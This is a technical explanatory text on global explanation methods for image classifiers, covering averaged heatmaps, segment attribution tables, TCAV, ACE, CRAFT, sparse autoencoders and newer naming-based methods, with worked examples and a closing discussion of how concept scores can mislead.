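Heatmaps can be combined even when a feature appears in a different place in each picture, as long as software can outline that feature. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) did this with photographs of skin lesions where doctors had marked the biopsy site in ink, to find out whether a convolutional network used the ink to make its diagnosis. A second network outlined the ink, and the researchers averaged the attributions inside the outline, first within each picture and then across pictures with the same diagnosis.

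The attribution on ink was higher for melanoma than for most other diagnoses, even though only 58% of melanomas had ink, compared with 74% of basal cell carcinomas. Pfau and colleagues suspect that ink looks similar to dark skin pigment, but they didn't test this. After they balanced the training data so that 66% of the pictures of each diagnosis had ink, the differences in attribution between diagnoses became smaller, though the change was not statistically significant.

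A more direct test was to blank out everything except the ink. The original network's diagnosis stayed the same for 52% of these pictures, although the lesion was gone. The output of the network trained on balanced data changed to "other" for 79% of them, a much more sensible response.

Global Saliency requires people to suspect a particular feature in advance. Hinns and Martens add that its result is hard to interpret by itself, because an average attribution of 15 means little without another segment or model to compare it with. Their Segment Attribution Tables apply the same calculation to many named segments at once. For segment $i$, the average attribution is

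$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}\, A_{x,y}$$

where $A$ is the heatmap, $M_i$ is 1 inside the segment and 0 elsewhere, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the segment. The method then drops the sign. Positive and negative values within a segment can cancel out, and a segment that counts against the class can rank as high as one that counts for it.

Each picture gives one table, with a row for each segment. Hinns and Martens combine the tables in two ways. Relative aggregation averages a segment's attribution over the pictures that contain it, while absolute aggregation uses all the pictures and counts the attribution as zero where the segment is missing. With 100 pictures, the two can rank segments differently:

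| | Watermark | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures containing it | 20 | 100 |
| Relative aggregation | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Absolute aggregation | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The relative figure is better for finding a rare shortcut, and the absolute figure is better for describing what matters across the whole class.

Dividing by the number of pixels also favours small segments. If a watermark of 100 pixels has a total attribution of 2 and a body of 10,000 pixels has a total of 50, the watermark averages 0.02 per pixel and the body only 0.005, although the body contributed 25 times as much. The tables also record each segment's total attribution and size, so people can check for this.

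In one application, Hinns and Martens used 100 photographs to explain how the convolutional network VGG16 recognises Chihuahuas. They asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic segments, edited the list and had a segmentation model outline them. The eyes ranked highest, followed by other parts of the face. Six heatmap methods gave similar rankings, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading. Their absolute ranking puts missing segments last, so any segment that the segmentation model often fails to find will rank low with every heatmap method.

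### The horse and zebra test

Hinns and Martens also took pictures of horses and zebras from ImageNet and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark's text varied, but its colour and size stayed the same. They trained a separate convolutional network for each proportion of watermarked zebra pictures, and made the tables from test pictures in which every zebra had a watermark.

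The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebras in the training data had one, before it had much effect on accuracy. At 25%, accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The difference eventually reached 50 points. By then the network called every picture with a watermark a zebra and every other picture a horse, so it got all the watermarked test pictures right and half of the clean ones.

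This shows that the tables can detect a shortcut that the network uses only a little, wherever it is in the picture. It doesn't show that they can detect a watermark that is rare in the pictures being explained, because every test zebra had one and the 15% refers to the training data. Relative aggregation should help with rare watermarks, but its average would then come from only a few pictures. Hinns and Martens themselves also put "watermark" on the list of segments. Someone who didn't suspect a watermark might have listed only parts of the animal, and the table would then have had no row for the watermark.

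A second experiment used photographs in which each action has a typical background, such as rock walls for climbing. The researchers compared a network trained on these pictures with one also trained on pictures of the actions in other places. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person ranked higher in the second network's tables. Still, the person came first in only one of the six tables, so even the less biased network seems to have relied heavily on the background.

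Named segments can also be useful without heatmaps. Hinns and Martens had earlier proposed counterfactual frequency tables in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024). To build a table, software edits a segment, for example by blurring it, and checks whether the predicted class changes. The table records how often the class changes for each segment name. If editing the watermark changes "horse" to another label in 18 of the 20 pictures that have one, this is direct evidence that the classifier's "horse" prediction depends on the watermark in those 18.

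Hinns and Martens now list several drawbacks. For some pictures, no edit changes the label, so the table contains no information about them. Running the classifier on many edited pictures is slow, and simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with large modern classifiers. The tables can also miss features that substitute for each other, like the ears and whiskers in the toy model.

### Turning regions into rules

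A table of averages ranks parts separately, but a network may need several parts together. The method of Rathore and Tadepalli, GEPC, describes a class with rules such as "head and wing" or "head and beak". It has four steps:

1. People label the parts in some of the pictures. For the bird and car datasets, this was 15% of the pictures in each class.
2. For each of the other pictures, software finds a labelled picture that looks similar, matches the two using the activations of a network, and copies the part names across.
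3. The search of Shitole and colleagues finds minimal sufficient explanations, the small groups of patches that are enough for the classifier by themselves. The software replaces each patch with the name of its part.
4. A procedure called greedy set cover chooses a short list of rules. It takes the rule that fits the most pictures, sets those pictures aside and repeats this with the ones that are left.

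Here is how the last step would work for ten pictures of a bird:

| Rule | Pictures it fits | New pictures when chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Head and wing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Head and beak | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 2 |
| Wing and tail | 4, 5, 9 | 1 |
| Background | 10 | 1 |

Rathore and Tadepalli show each rule's share in a pie chart and count each picture only once, under the first rule that fits it. "Head and beak" would therefore get 20% of the chart, although it fits half of the pictures. A reader who took these shares as a measure of importance would greatly underestimate the beak. The last rule covers only one picture but may be the most interesting, because it suggests that the background can be enough for the classification.

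The researchers checked the copied part names against a collection of pictures in which people had already labelled every picture's parts. Across 158 classes, an average of 84.3% of the patches got the right name, with 95% for sports cars and 84% for a breed of hound. If each name had an 84.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three names in a three-part rule would be right only about 60% of the time.

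Rathore and Tadepalli made the rules from 70% of the pictures and measured how many of the remaining 30% they covered. They also tried rules about the arrangement of parts, such as "head above body". For birds and cars, these covered more pictures than the simpler rules did, partly because "head above body" can combine several more specific rules, but they covered fewer for ImageNet. Rathore and Tadepalli had removed all arrangements that involved the background, which they considered uninformative. That makes the rules easier to read, but it could hide a shortcut like the snow behind the wolves.

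Rules with high coverage may still be unable to replace the classifier. Rathore and Tadepalli point out that the same rule may fit several classes. "Head and wing" may be enough for the network to recognise both a bee-eater and an albatross, because the rule leaves out what those parts look like. Methods that test for concepts such as stripes or a colour partly address this problem.

### Which errors remain after averaging?

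The methods need different things in advance, and errors enter their summaries in different ways:

| Method | What people must provide | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Average maps | Objects that line up, for example with boxes | Different poses blur together |
| Submodular pick | Features that match between pictures | A feature that the explanations miss can't affect the choice |
| SpRAy | Many maps of a class and someone to interpret the groups | Noise or movement can split a group or hide it |
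| Global Saliency | One suspected feature and a model that outlines it | Attribution just outside the outline doesn't count |
| Segment Attribution Tables | A list of names and a segmentation model | Wrong or missing segments, as well as errors in the heatmaps |
| Counterfactual frequency tables | Named segments and a realistic way to edit them | The edit itself may confuse the classifier |
| GEPC | Part labels for some of the pictures | Wrong part names, and sufficient regions that the search misses |

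Averaging many maps reduces random errors but not errors that every map shares. If the noise in a pixel's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is independent between pictures, the average of 100 maps has an error of about 0.03. In the test with the blind strip, however, Grad-CAM regularly highlighted a part of the picture that the network couldn't use, and an average of a thousand such maps would highlight it too. The average might look more convincing than a single map because it would have less random noise.

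Segment Attribution Tables can also turn random noise into an error that adding more pictures doesn't remove, because they drop the sign before they average over pictures. Suppose a model ignores both a watermark of 100 pixels and a body of 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's attribution is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one picture, the watermark's average will typically be about 0.1 away from zero, and the body's about 0.01. Without their signs, these errors can't cancel between pictures, so the watermark looks ten times as important as the body. Neighbouring pixels in real heatmaps often have similar errors, which would make the difference smaller.

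A good check is to make the same table for a network trained on pictures without the watermark. If the watermark ranks just as high there, its rank is not evidence of a shortcut. The horse and zebra test includes a similar comparison. The watermark's rank rose as more of the training pictures contained it, which noise alone would not explain.

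## How can a model be tested for the concepts it uses across a class?

Like single heatmaps, averages over named regions can't separate a zebra's stripes from its shape or colour. Concept methods try to separate them by measuring how the class score changes when a layer's activations move in the direction of a concept such as stripes.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known of these methods is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from Kim and colleagues. Suppose we want to know whether a trained network uses stripes to recognise zebras. TCAV takes six steps:

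1. Collect example pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the vector at right angles to this classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, and scale it to a length of 1. This is the concept activation vector.
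5. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the "zebra" score would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the vector.
6. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The rate of change in the fifth step is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations for picture $x$, $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$, and $v_C$ is the vector for concept $C$. If $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$, the TCAV score is

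$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Take a layer with only two activations, a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra pictures:

| Zebra picture | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 2 | (2, -1) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (-1, 0.5) | -0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |

For the second picture, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 - 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

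The network needs no retraining, and the example pictures don't have to come from its training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used just 30 pictures from an image search.

The vector stands for whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be the intended concept. To check this, Kim and colleagues sorted other pictures by how closely their activations lined up with a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example pictures. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in similar directions. To separate related concepts, researchers can train the linear classifier to tell one from the others, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random pictures.

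### Why a score needs a comparison with random concepts

Any collection of pictures produces a vector, and therefore a score. In the example above, the vector (0.8, -0.6) is at right angles to the one for stripes. It gives sensitivities of 0.2, 2.2, -1.1 and 0.4, so it also scores 0.75. A vector pointing the opposite way would score 0.25.

Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold because they test more than one hypothesis. Scores for a meaningless concept should scatter around 0.5, while scores for a meaningful one should be consistently higher or lower. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception, "dotted" got high scores for zebras in some runs but did not pass the test.

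Passing the test means the influence is consistent, but it may still be small. For example, with 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average score of 0.53 would pass easily.

Training so many classifiers takes time. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces them with a quicker calculation of the vector, and the resulting TCAV scores for GoogLeNet led to the same conclusions as scores from the usual method.

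### From fire engines to eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Many results were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others pointed to biases in the training data, such as a strong link between "female" and the class "apron". For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show people holding them. In a controlled experiment with captions written into the pictures, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on.

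In the medical example, a network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can damage sight. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade these photographs by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment, so Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts.

For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign that they don't. For grade 1, the scores partly conflicted with the doctors' rules. HMA, a type of aneurysm more common at grade 2, had a relatively high score. The network also often graded mild cases as grade 2 instead of grade 1. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

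This is a plausible explanation for the over-grading, but the scores don't establish it. A high score for HMA at grade 1 means that moving towards HMA raises the grade 1 score, which by itself would make the network more likely to choose grade 1. Moving towards HMA causes over-grading only if it raises the grade 2 score by more, for example by 0.5 when the grade 1 score rises by 0.2. One could check this by calculating both changes for each mild case, or by editing the aneurysms out of the over-graded photographs.

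### Measuring how much a concept contributes

TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If the first sensitivity in the zebra example were 140 instead of 1.4, the score would still be 0.75. *Visual-TCAV* points out that "grass" and "dimples" could therefore have the same score for the class "golf ball" even if one contributed far more.

Its own method applies Integrated Gradients to a layer's activations, using an all-zero baseline. It gives more weight to feature maps that respond to the concept, and it counts attribution only where the concept appears in the picture. Averaging the result over, say, 200 pictures of zebras gives a score for the class. In a network trained to classify celebrities by gender, both "lipstick" and "beard" contributed substantially. In a controlled experiment where the right answer was known, the method matched it better than TCAV did. The contributions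 can't be added across concepts, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

### Finding concepts by clustering pieces of images

Like Segment Attribution Tables, TCAV and Visual-TCAV can test only the features that somebody thinks of. Other methods therefore look for concepts automatically. The method of Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, is called ACE. For one class, it works as follows:

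1. Cut each of 50 pictures into pieces at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Enlarge each piece to the network's usual input size and record the activations it produces in a late layer.
3. Sort the 7,250 pieces into 25 clusters with similar activations, keep the 40 pieces closest to the centre of each, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures.
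4. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples and calculate its TCAV score.

The cleaning in the third step makes the concepts more coherent, but it would also discard a shortcut that appears in only two or three of the 50 pictures.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes with Inception v3. For police vans, the tyres and the word "Police" were important, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 of that class's training pictures and found jerseys in 48.

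They then tested whether the concepts alone were enough for the network to recognize a class. They pasted pieces from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture, which removed the normal arrangement of parts. The network labeled more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and over 40% correctly for more than half of the classes. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the TCAV scores because it shows directly that jerseys without a game around them can produce the label "basketball".

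People also found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six image pieces 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

However, the clusters don't always match human concepts. ACE separated wavy, calm and shiny ocean into three concepts with similarly high scores. The network may represent them differently, or the clustering may have split a single concept.

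### Splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each piece of an image into one cluster, even if the piece shows both fur and grass. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) allows several concepts in the same piece. It starts with random crops of all the images the network assigned to a class, including those it got wrong, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the correct labels.

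The activations of the crops form a table $A$, with one row per crop. CRAFT approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers, a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation:

$$\min_{U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^{T} \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept is in one crop. Suppose the vector for "fur" is (1, 0, 2) and the vector for "grass" is (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (2, 1, 5) then contains two units of fur and one of grass. People still have to name each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

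If a concept makes no sense to people, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer to find narrower concepts, since the network may not yet have merged different things there. In a test, 73 participants chose the narrower concept as the better match for a crop about 75% of the time. Narrower concepts also made it easier to spot an intruder among five crops, though the improvement was statistically significant only for people without machine learning expertise.

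To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how much the class score $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } i)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the average variation that remains when only concept $i$ changes. This includes effects that depend on other concepts, which helps when two concepts can substitute for each other. In the earlier toy model, which uses the ears or the whiskers, whichever are clearer, each part gets an index of 0.6 for a cat that shows both perfectly. The indices add up to 1.2 because the joint effect of the two parts counts towards both. If the model averaged the two parts instead, each index would be 0.5.

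Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images. When they ranked concepts by Sobol index instead of TCAV score, the network's score fell faster as they removed concepts in that order and recovered faster as they added them. CRAFT also helped people predict a classifier's decisions in two of three tasks.

CRAFT can then draw a separate heatmap for each concept. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and something like ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow. The network seems to have treated the spacesuit's legs as ski trousers. The researchers named the concepts based on their own interpretation, which could be tested by, for example, replacing the moon's surface with a tiled floor.

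### Following one channel back to the pixels

Concept relevance propagation, which *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* introduced, uses the network's own channels as concepts. A channel is the part of a layer that produces one feature map. The method works like layer-wise relevance propagation, except that at a chosen layer it passes back only the relevance of the selected channel:

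$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, \delta_j R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $\delta_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to the selected channel and 0 otherwise. If $\delta_j$ is 1 for every neuron, the result is the ordinary heatmap.

Suppose a bird photograph has a total relevance of 0.9, of which 0.5 passes through a channel for red feathers, 0.3 through a channel for beaks and 0.1 through all the others. The method draws a separate map for each channel, and these maps add up to the ordinary heatmap. The feather and beak maps may both be bright on the head, but the viewer can tell which feature each one shows.

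To link a channel to the whole dataset, researchers search for the pictures in which it had the most relevance. Seeing these next to the map helps people work out what the channel responds to. Relevance is a better guide than activation because a channel can be very active without affecting the class score. But a channel often responds to several unrelated things that no single name can describe.

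### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) applies one to a vision transformer and gives the usual equations:

$$g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e (z - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \tilde{z} = W_d\, g(z) + b_d$$

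The activations $z$ go in, $g(z)$ lists the strength of each feature, and $\tilde{z}$ is the reconstruction. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

$$\lVert z - \tilde{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |g_k(z)|$$

Unlike CRAFT, which uses a small number of concepts, a sparse autoencoder usually has far more features than the layer has activations. The penalty determines which features it uses. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 units of the first and 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or 5 units of the third alone. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the third feature alone.

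Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of large medical imaging models. Ten features were enough to recover up to 87.8% of the original performance on later tasks, and a language model could describe specific features in words. This suggests that a few features can hold much of the useful information, although 87.8% is the best result, not the average.

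A sparse autoencoder learns only to reconstruct a model's activations, so a feature it finds may be active in pictures of a class without affecting the class score. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features affected the predictions of a ConvNeXt classifier of aircraft types by suppressing selected features and, separately, by blurring patches of the image. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures and affected the predictions. Others mixed several meanings, and the features showed only roughly where things were in the picture.

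It is also hard to judge how well the features match concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) explains that measures of the autoencoder's structure carry over from language models to images, but tests of what the features mean have to be redesigned. A concept may also not appear among the features at all. *Visual-TCAV* argues for continuing to test concepts that people choose themselves, because automatic methods often miss ones that matter.

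### Starting from names

With all of these automatic methods, somebody has to name the concepts afterwards. Two methods from 2026 start with the names instead.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, call theirs Language-Anchored Decomposition, or LAD. A language model proposes 25 short descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, then scores each description at each position in the picture, with a small red circle marking the position. These scores form a table $S$. CRAFT learns both of its tables, but LAD keeps $S$ fixed and learns only the concept vectors that best reconstruct the classifier's activations $\bar{A}$:

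$$\min_{W \geq 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \bar{A} - S W^{T} \rVert_F^2$$

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with CRAFT and two related methods, FACE and ICE. They measured how well the prediction recovers when the most important concepts are put back (insertion) and how much it suffers when they are removed (deletion). Higher is better for both:

| Method | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Retina, deletion | Skin, deletion |
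|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.954 | 0.418 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.254 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.850 | 0.366 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.455 | not reported |

The ImageNet results cover 500 classes and the convolutional network ResNet34. When LAD learned both tables, its deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507, so the descriptions help it find directions the classifier uses.

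These scores don't show that the names are right, because they would be the same if "pointy ears" and "green eyes" were swapped. The evidence for the names comes from looking at the maps. In photographs of electric guitars, the map for "maple neck" highlighted the neck each time. In skin photographs, the concepts mostly formed a ring around the edge of the lesion and left out its interior, where dermatologists find much of the evidence. Removing these concepts changed the prediction much less than it did in retina photographs, which suggests that the classifier was also using the interior.

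ConEx, from Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, also begins with a language model's list. A segmentation model outlines each property in the pictures, and ConEx keeps those that appear in at least 15% of a class's pictures and meet a threshold for covering the object. It calculates a concept vector by subtracting the average activations of 100 segments without the concept from the average of 100 with it. For each picture, it then multiplies a map of where the concept appears by a map from layer-wise relevance propagation. The importance of concept $k$ for class $c$ is the average total of these combined maps:

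$$G_k^c = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x \in D_c} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{CIM}^c_{k,(i,j)}(x)$$

where $D_c$ is the set of pictures of the class and $\mathrm{CIM}$ is the combined map.

For ImageNet, this process kept 3,602 concepts. When the researchers revealed concepts in order of importance to ResNet50, ConEx scored 51.2, compared with 48.2 for a method called MCD and 44.9 for ACE. It also had the best results on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of invented birds. In a separate test, 58 people saw a highlighted concept and chose the matching explanation from five options. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD.

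The results are good for explanations of single pictures, but they don't directly test the class-level average $G_k^c$. ConEx could also miss the shortcuts that people most want to find. A language model asked to describe a horse is unlikely to mention a watermark, and snow behind a wolf would probably fail the requirement to cover the object. Elisha and colleagues present the focus on recognisable properties as a way to keep accidental background features out of explanations, but an explanation that omits those features is unfaithful when the classifier relies on them.

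### Concepts that are hard to locate

Neither LAD nor ConEx can reliably show where a concept is in an image when the model is a vision transformer. When Akash and colleagues tried LAD on the transformer ViT-B/16, the map for an elephant's "large ears" covered the whole head and its outline. Removing concepts had almost no effect, partly because this network predicts from the class token, a separate summary that the removal left unchanged. For transformers, ConEx produces class-level scores but no maps.

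Transformers mix information from distant patches, even in early layers, so the patch where a feature is most active may have little to do with the feature's meaning. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) address this by calculating which pixels caused a particular activation in a particular image. They call these pixels the instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF.

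Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of CLIP's image network, then traced each feature's activation back through the autoencoder and the transformer to the pixels. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, but the trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another, which they named "Three", seemed to have no consistent meaning until the traces led to three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in the next, and the digit 3 on a ball in another.

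To test the traces, they started with a blank picture, added patches in order of importance and recorded how quickly the feature became active again. Across the layers, the traced patches generally restored the feature's activity faster than the patches where it had been most active. This is good evidence that the traces identify what activates a feature, but it doesn't show that the feature affects any class. The name "Three" could also turn out to be wrong on new pictures.

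In a separate analysis of ResNet50, Kim, Han and Kwak built a graph of how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in the next. They used clusters of activations as concepts because sparse autoencoders reconstructed most layers badly. In six of the eight layers they compared, the autoencoders' relative error was between 1.25 and 1.90, whereas replacing all the activations with zeros would give an error of 1. These autoencoders were therefore probably poorly trained, and the comparison is weak evidence against the technique in general.

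The graph can suggest why a particular prediction went wrong. When ResNet50 mislabelled a tiger cat as a boxer dog, the graph showed one chain of concepts leading from stripes in the lower half of the picture to "tiger cat" and another leading from the upper half to "boxer". The researchers validated the links between layers on 100 pictures by removing concepts in one layer and measuring the effect on concepts in a later one. Removing the concepts in the boxer chain and checking whether the label changes to "tiger cat" would directly test the explanation for this error.

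## How can global explanations mislead?

A concept score or class summary describes many pictures at once, which a heatmap can't do. But the score or summary reduces hundreds of pictures to a single number or a short list, and it also depends on choices unrelated to the network, such as which pictures of stripes someone collected.

### What one number hides

The TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Here are four invented concepts, each tested on the same 100 zebra pictures:

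| Concept | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 in 50 pictures, -2 in 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dust | 0.001 in 50 pictures, -0.001 in 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stripes | 2 in 90 pictures, -2 in 10 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Sky | 0.001 in 90 pictures, -5 in 10 | 0.9 | -0.5 |

Dust and grass both score 0.5, which people usually take to mean that a concept has no effect. That is about right for dust, but grass has a large effect in every picture, raising the zebra score in half of them and lowering it in the other half. Stripes and sky both score 0.9, although sky does almost nothing in 90 pictures and strongly lowers the zebra score in the other 10. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a concept with a sensitivity of exactly zero in every picture scores 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the class score.

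Kim and colleagues mentioned in the original paper that one could account for the size of the sensitivities. The average in the last column does this and separates stripes from sky, but it can't separate grass from dust because the positive and negative values cancel. A histogram of the 100 sensitivities would separate all four, and TCAV already calculates these values.

Splitting the class can then explain the histogram. If the zebras with positive values for grass live in the wild and the others live in zoos, separate scores of 1 and 0 are much more informative than a joint score of 0.5. Someone who doesn't know which groups to try could start with the clusters that SpRAy finds. But if they try 20 arbitrary splits, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

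Any class average can hide the importance of a rare feature. Suppose a copyright notice contributes 0.6 to the class score in 5% of horse pictures and nothing in the rest, while a fence contributes 0.03 in every picture. Both average 0.03, but only the notice is likely to decide any labels. TCAV has the same problem. If the sensitivity to a concept is clearly positive in 5 of 100 pictures and has a random sign in the other 95, the expected score is 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected if all the signs were random.

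Average heatmaps lose information in the same way, so it makes sense to look at a few individual heatmaps from each end of the histogram.

### Scores that change between runs

TCAV computes a different concept vector for each set of random comparison pictures. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn that a concept might therefore score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of both the vector and the sensitivities falls in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many pictures cuts the variance to a tenth. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as the number of random pictures increased.

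This happens because some pictures have a true sensitivity close to zero. With few random pictures, the estimate for such a picture might be 0.1 or -0.1. With a hundred times as many, it might be 0.01 or -0.01, but the sign could still be positive or negative. These borderline pictures can change sign together because they all share one concept vector. If 50 of 100 pictures are clearly positive, 20 are clearly negative and 30 are borderline, the score could jump between 0.5 and 0.8.

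Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many small runs instead of one large one. With 2,000 random pictures, one could do 20 runs of 100 and average the scores. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller runs have noisier vectors, which pulls the average towards 0.5. They prefer to use all the pictures for one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

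$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity for picture $i$, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation due to the choice of example pictures, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of zero counts as a vote of 0.5, half a standard deviation as 0.69, and two standard deviations as 0.98. If the noise is normal, and if positive and negative effects were equally plausible beforehand, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

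This fixes the coin tosses, but a high score can still come from negligible effects. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as a vote of 0.69 if $\tau_i$ is 0.002. With a hundred times as many example pictures, $\tau_i$ falls to 0.0002 and the vote rises to almost 1, though the effect hasn't changed. The graded score measures confidence in the direction of an effect, so people still need the histogram to see its size.

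LIME and plain-gradient heatmaps have a similar weakness.

### Whose pictures define the concept?

Averaging over random pictures doesn't help if the concept's own examples are unsuitable. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of examples matters by explaining the same network twice, first with concepts from ADE20k and then with concepts from Pascal. Both are collections of photographs with labels for objects and their parts. The network, a convolutional ResNet18, recognised 365 kinds of scene.

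They started with a simple method that predicts the network's output from a list of the objects in each picture. These were the most important objects for three of the scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

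The network is the same in both columns, so the dog may appear in the Pascal column because 12% of Pascal photographs contain one, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. Someone who saw only the Pascal column might suspect that the network identifies corn fields by dogs.

Another method, NetDissect, names single neurons after the objects that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names depending on which image collection was used, ADE20k or Pascal. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

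For TCAV, the researchers compared the two vectors for each of 32 concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was only about 0.08, although both sets of vectors accurately separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it. A layer has hundreds of activations, so many different directions can separate the same pictures. The low similarity doesn't prove that the TCAV scores would differ, but it means that the direction for "bag" is not a fixed property of the network.

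Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. They admit this is hard to do because very few large datasets have concept labels.

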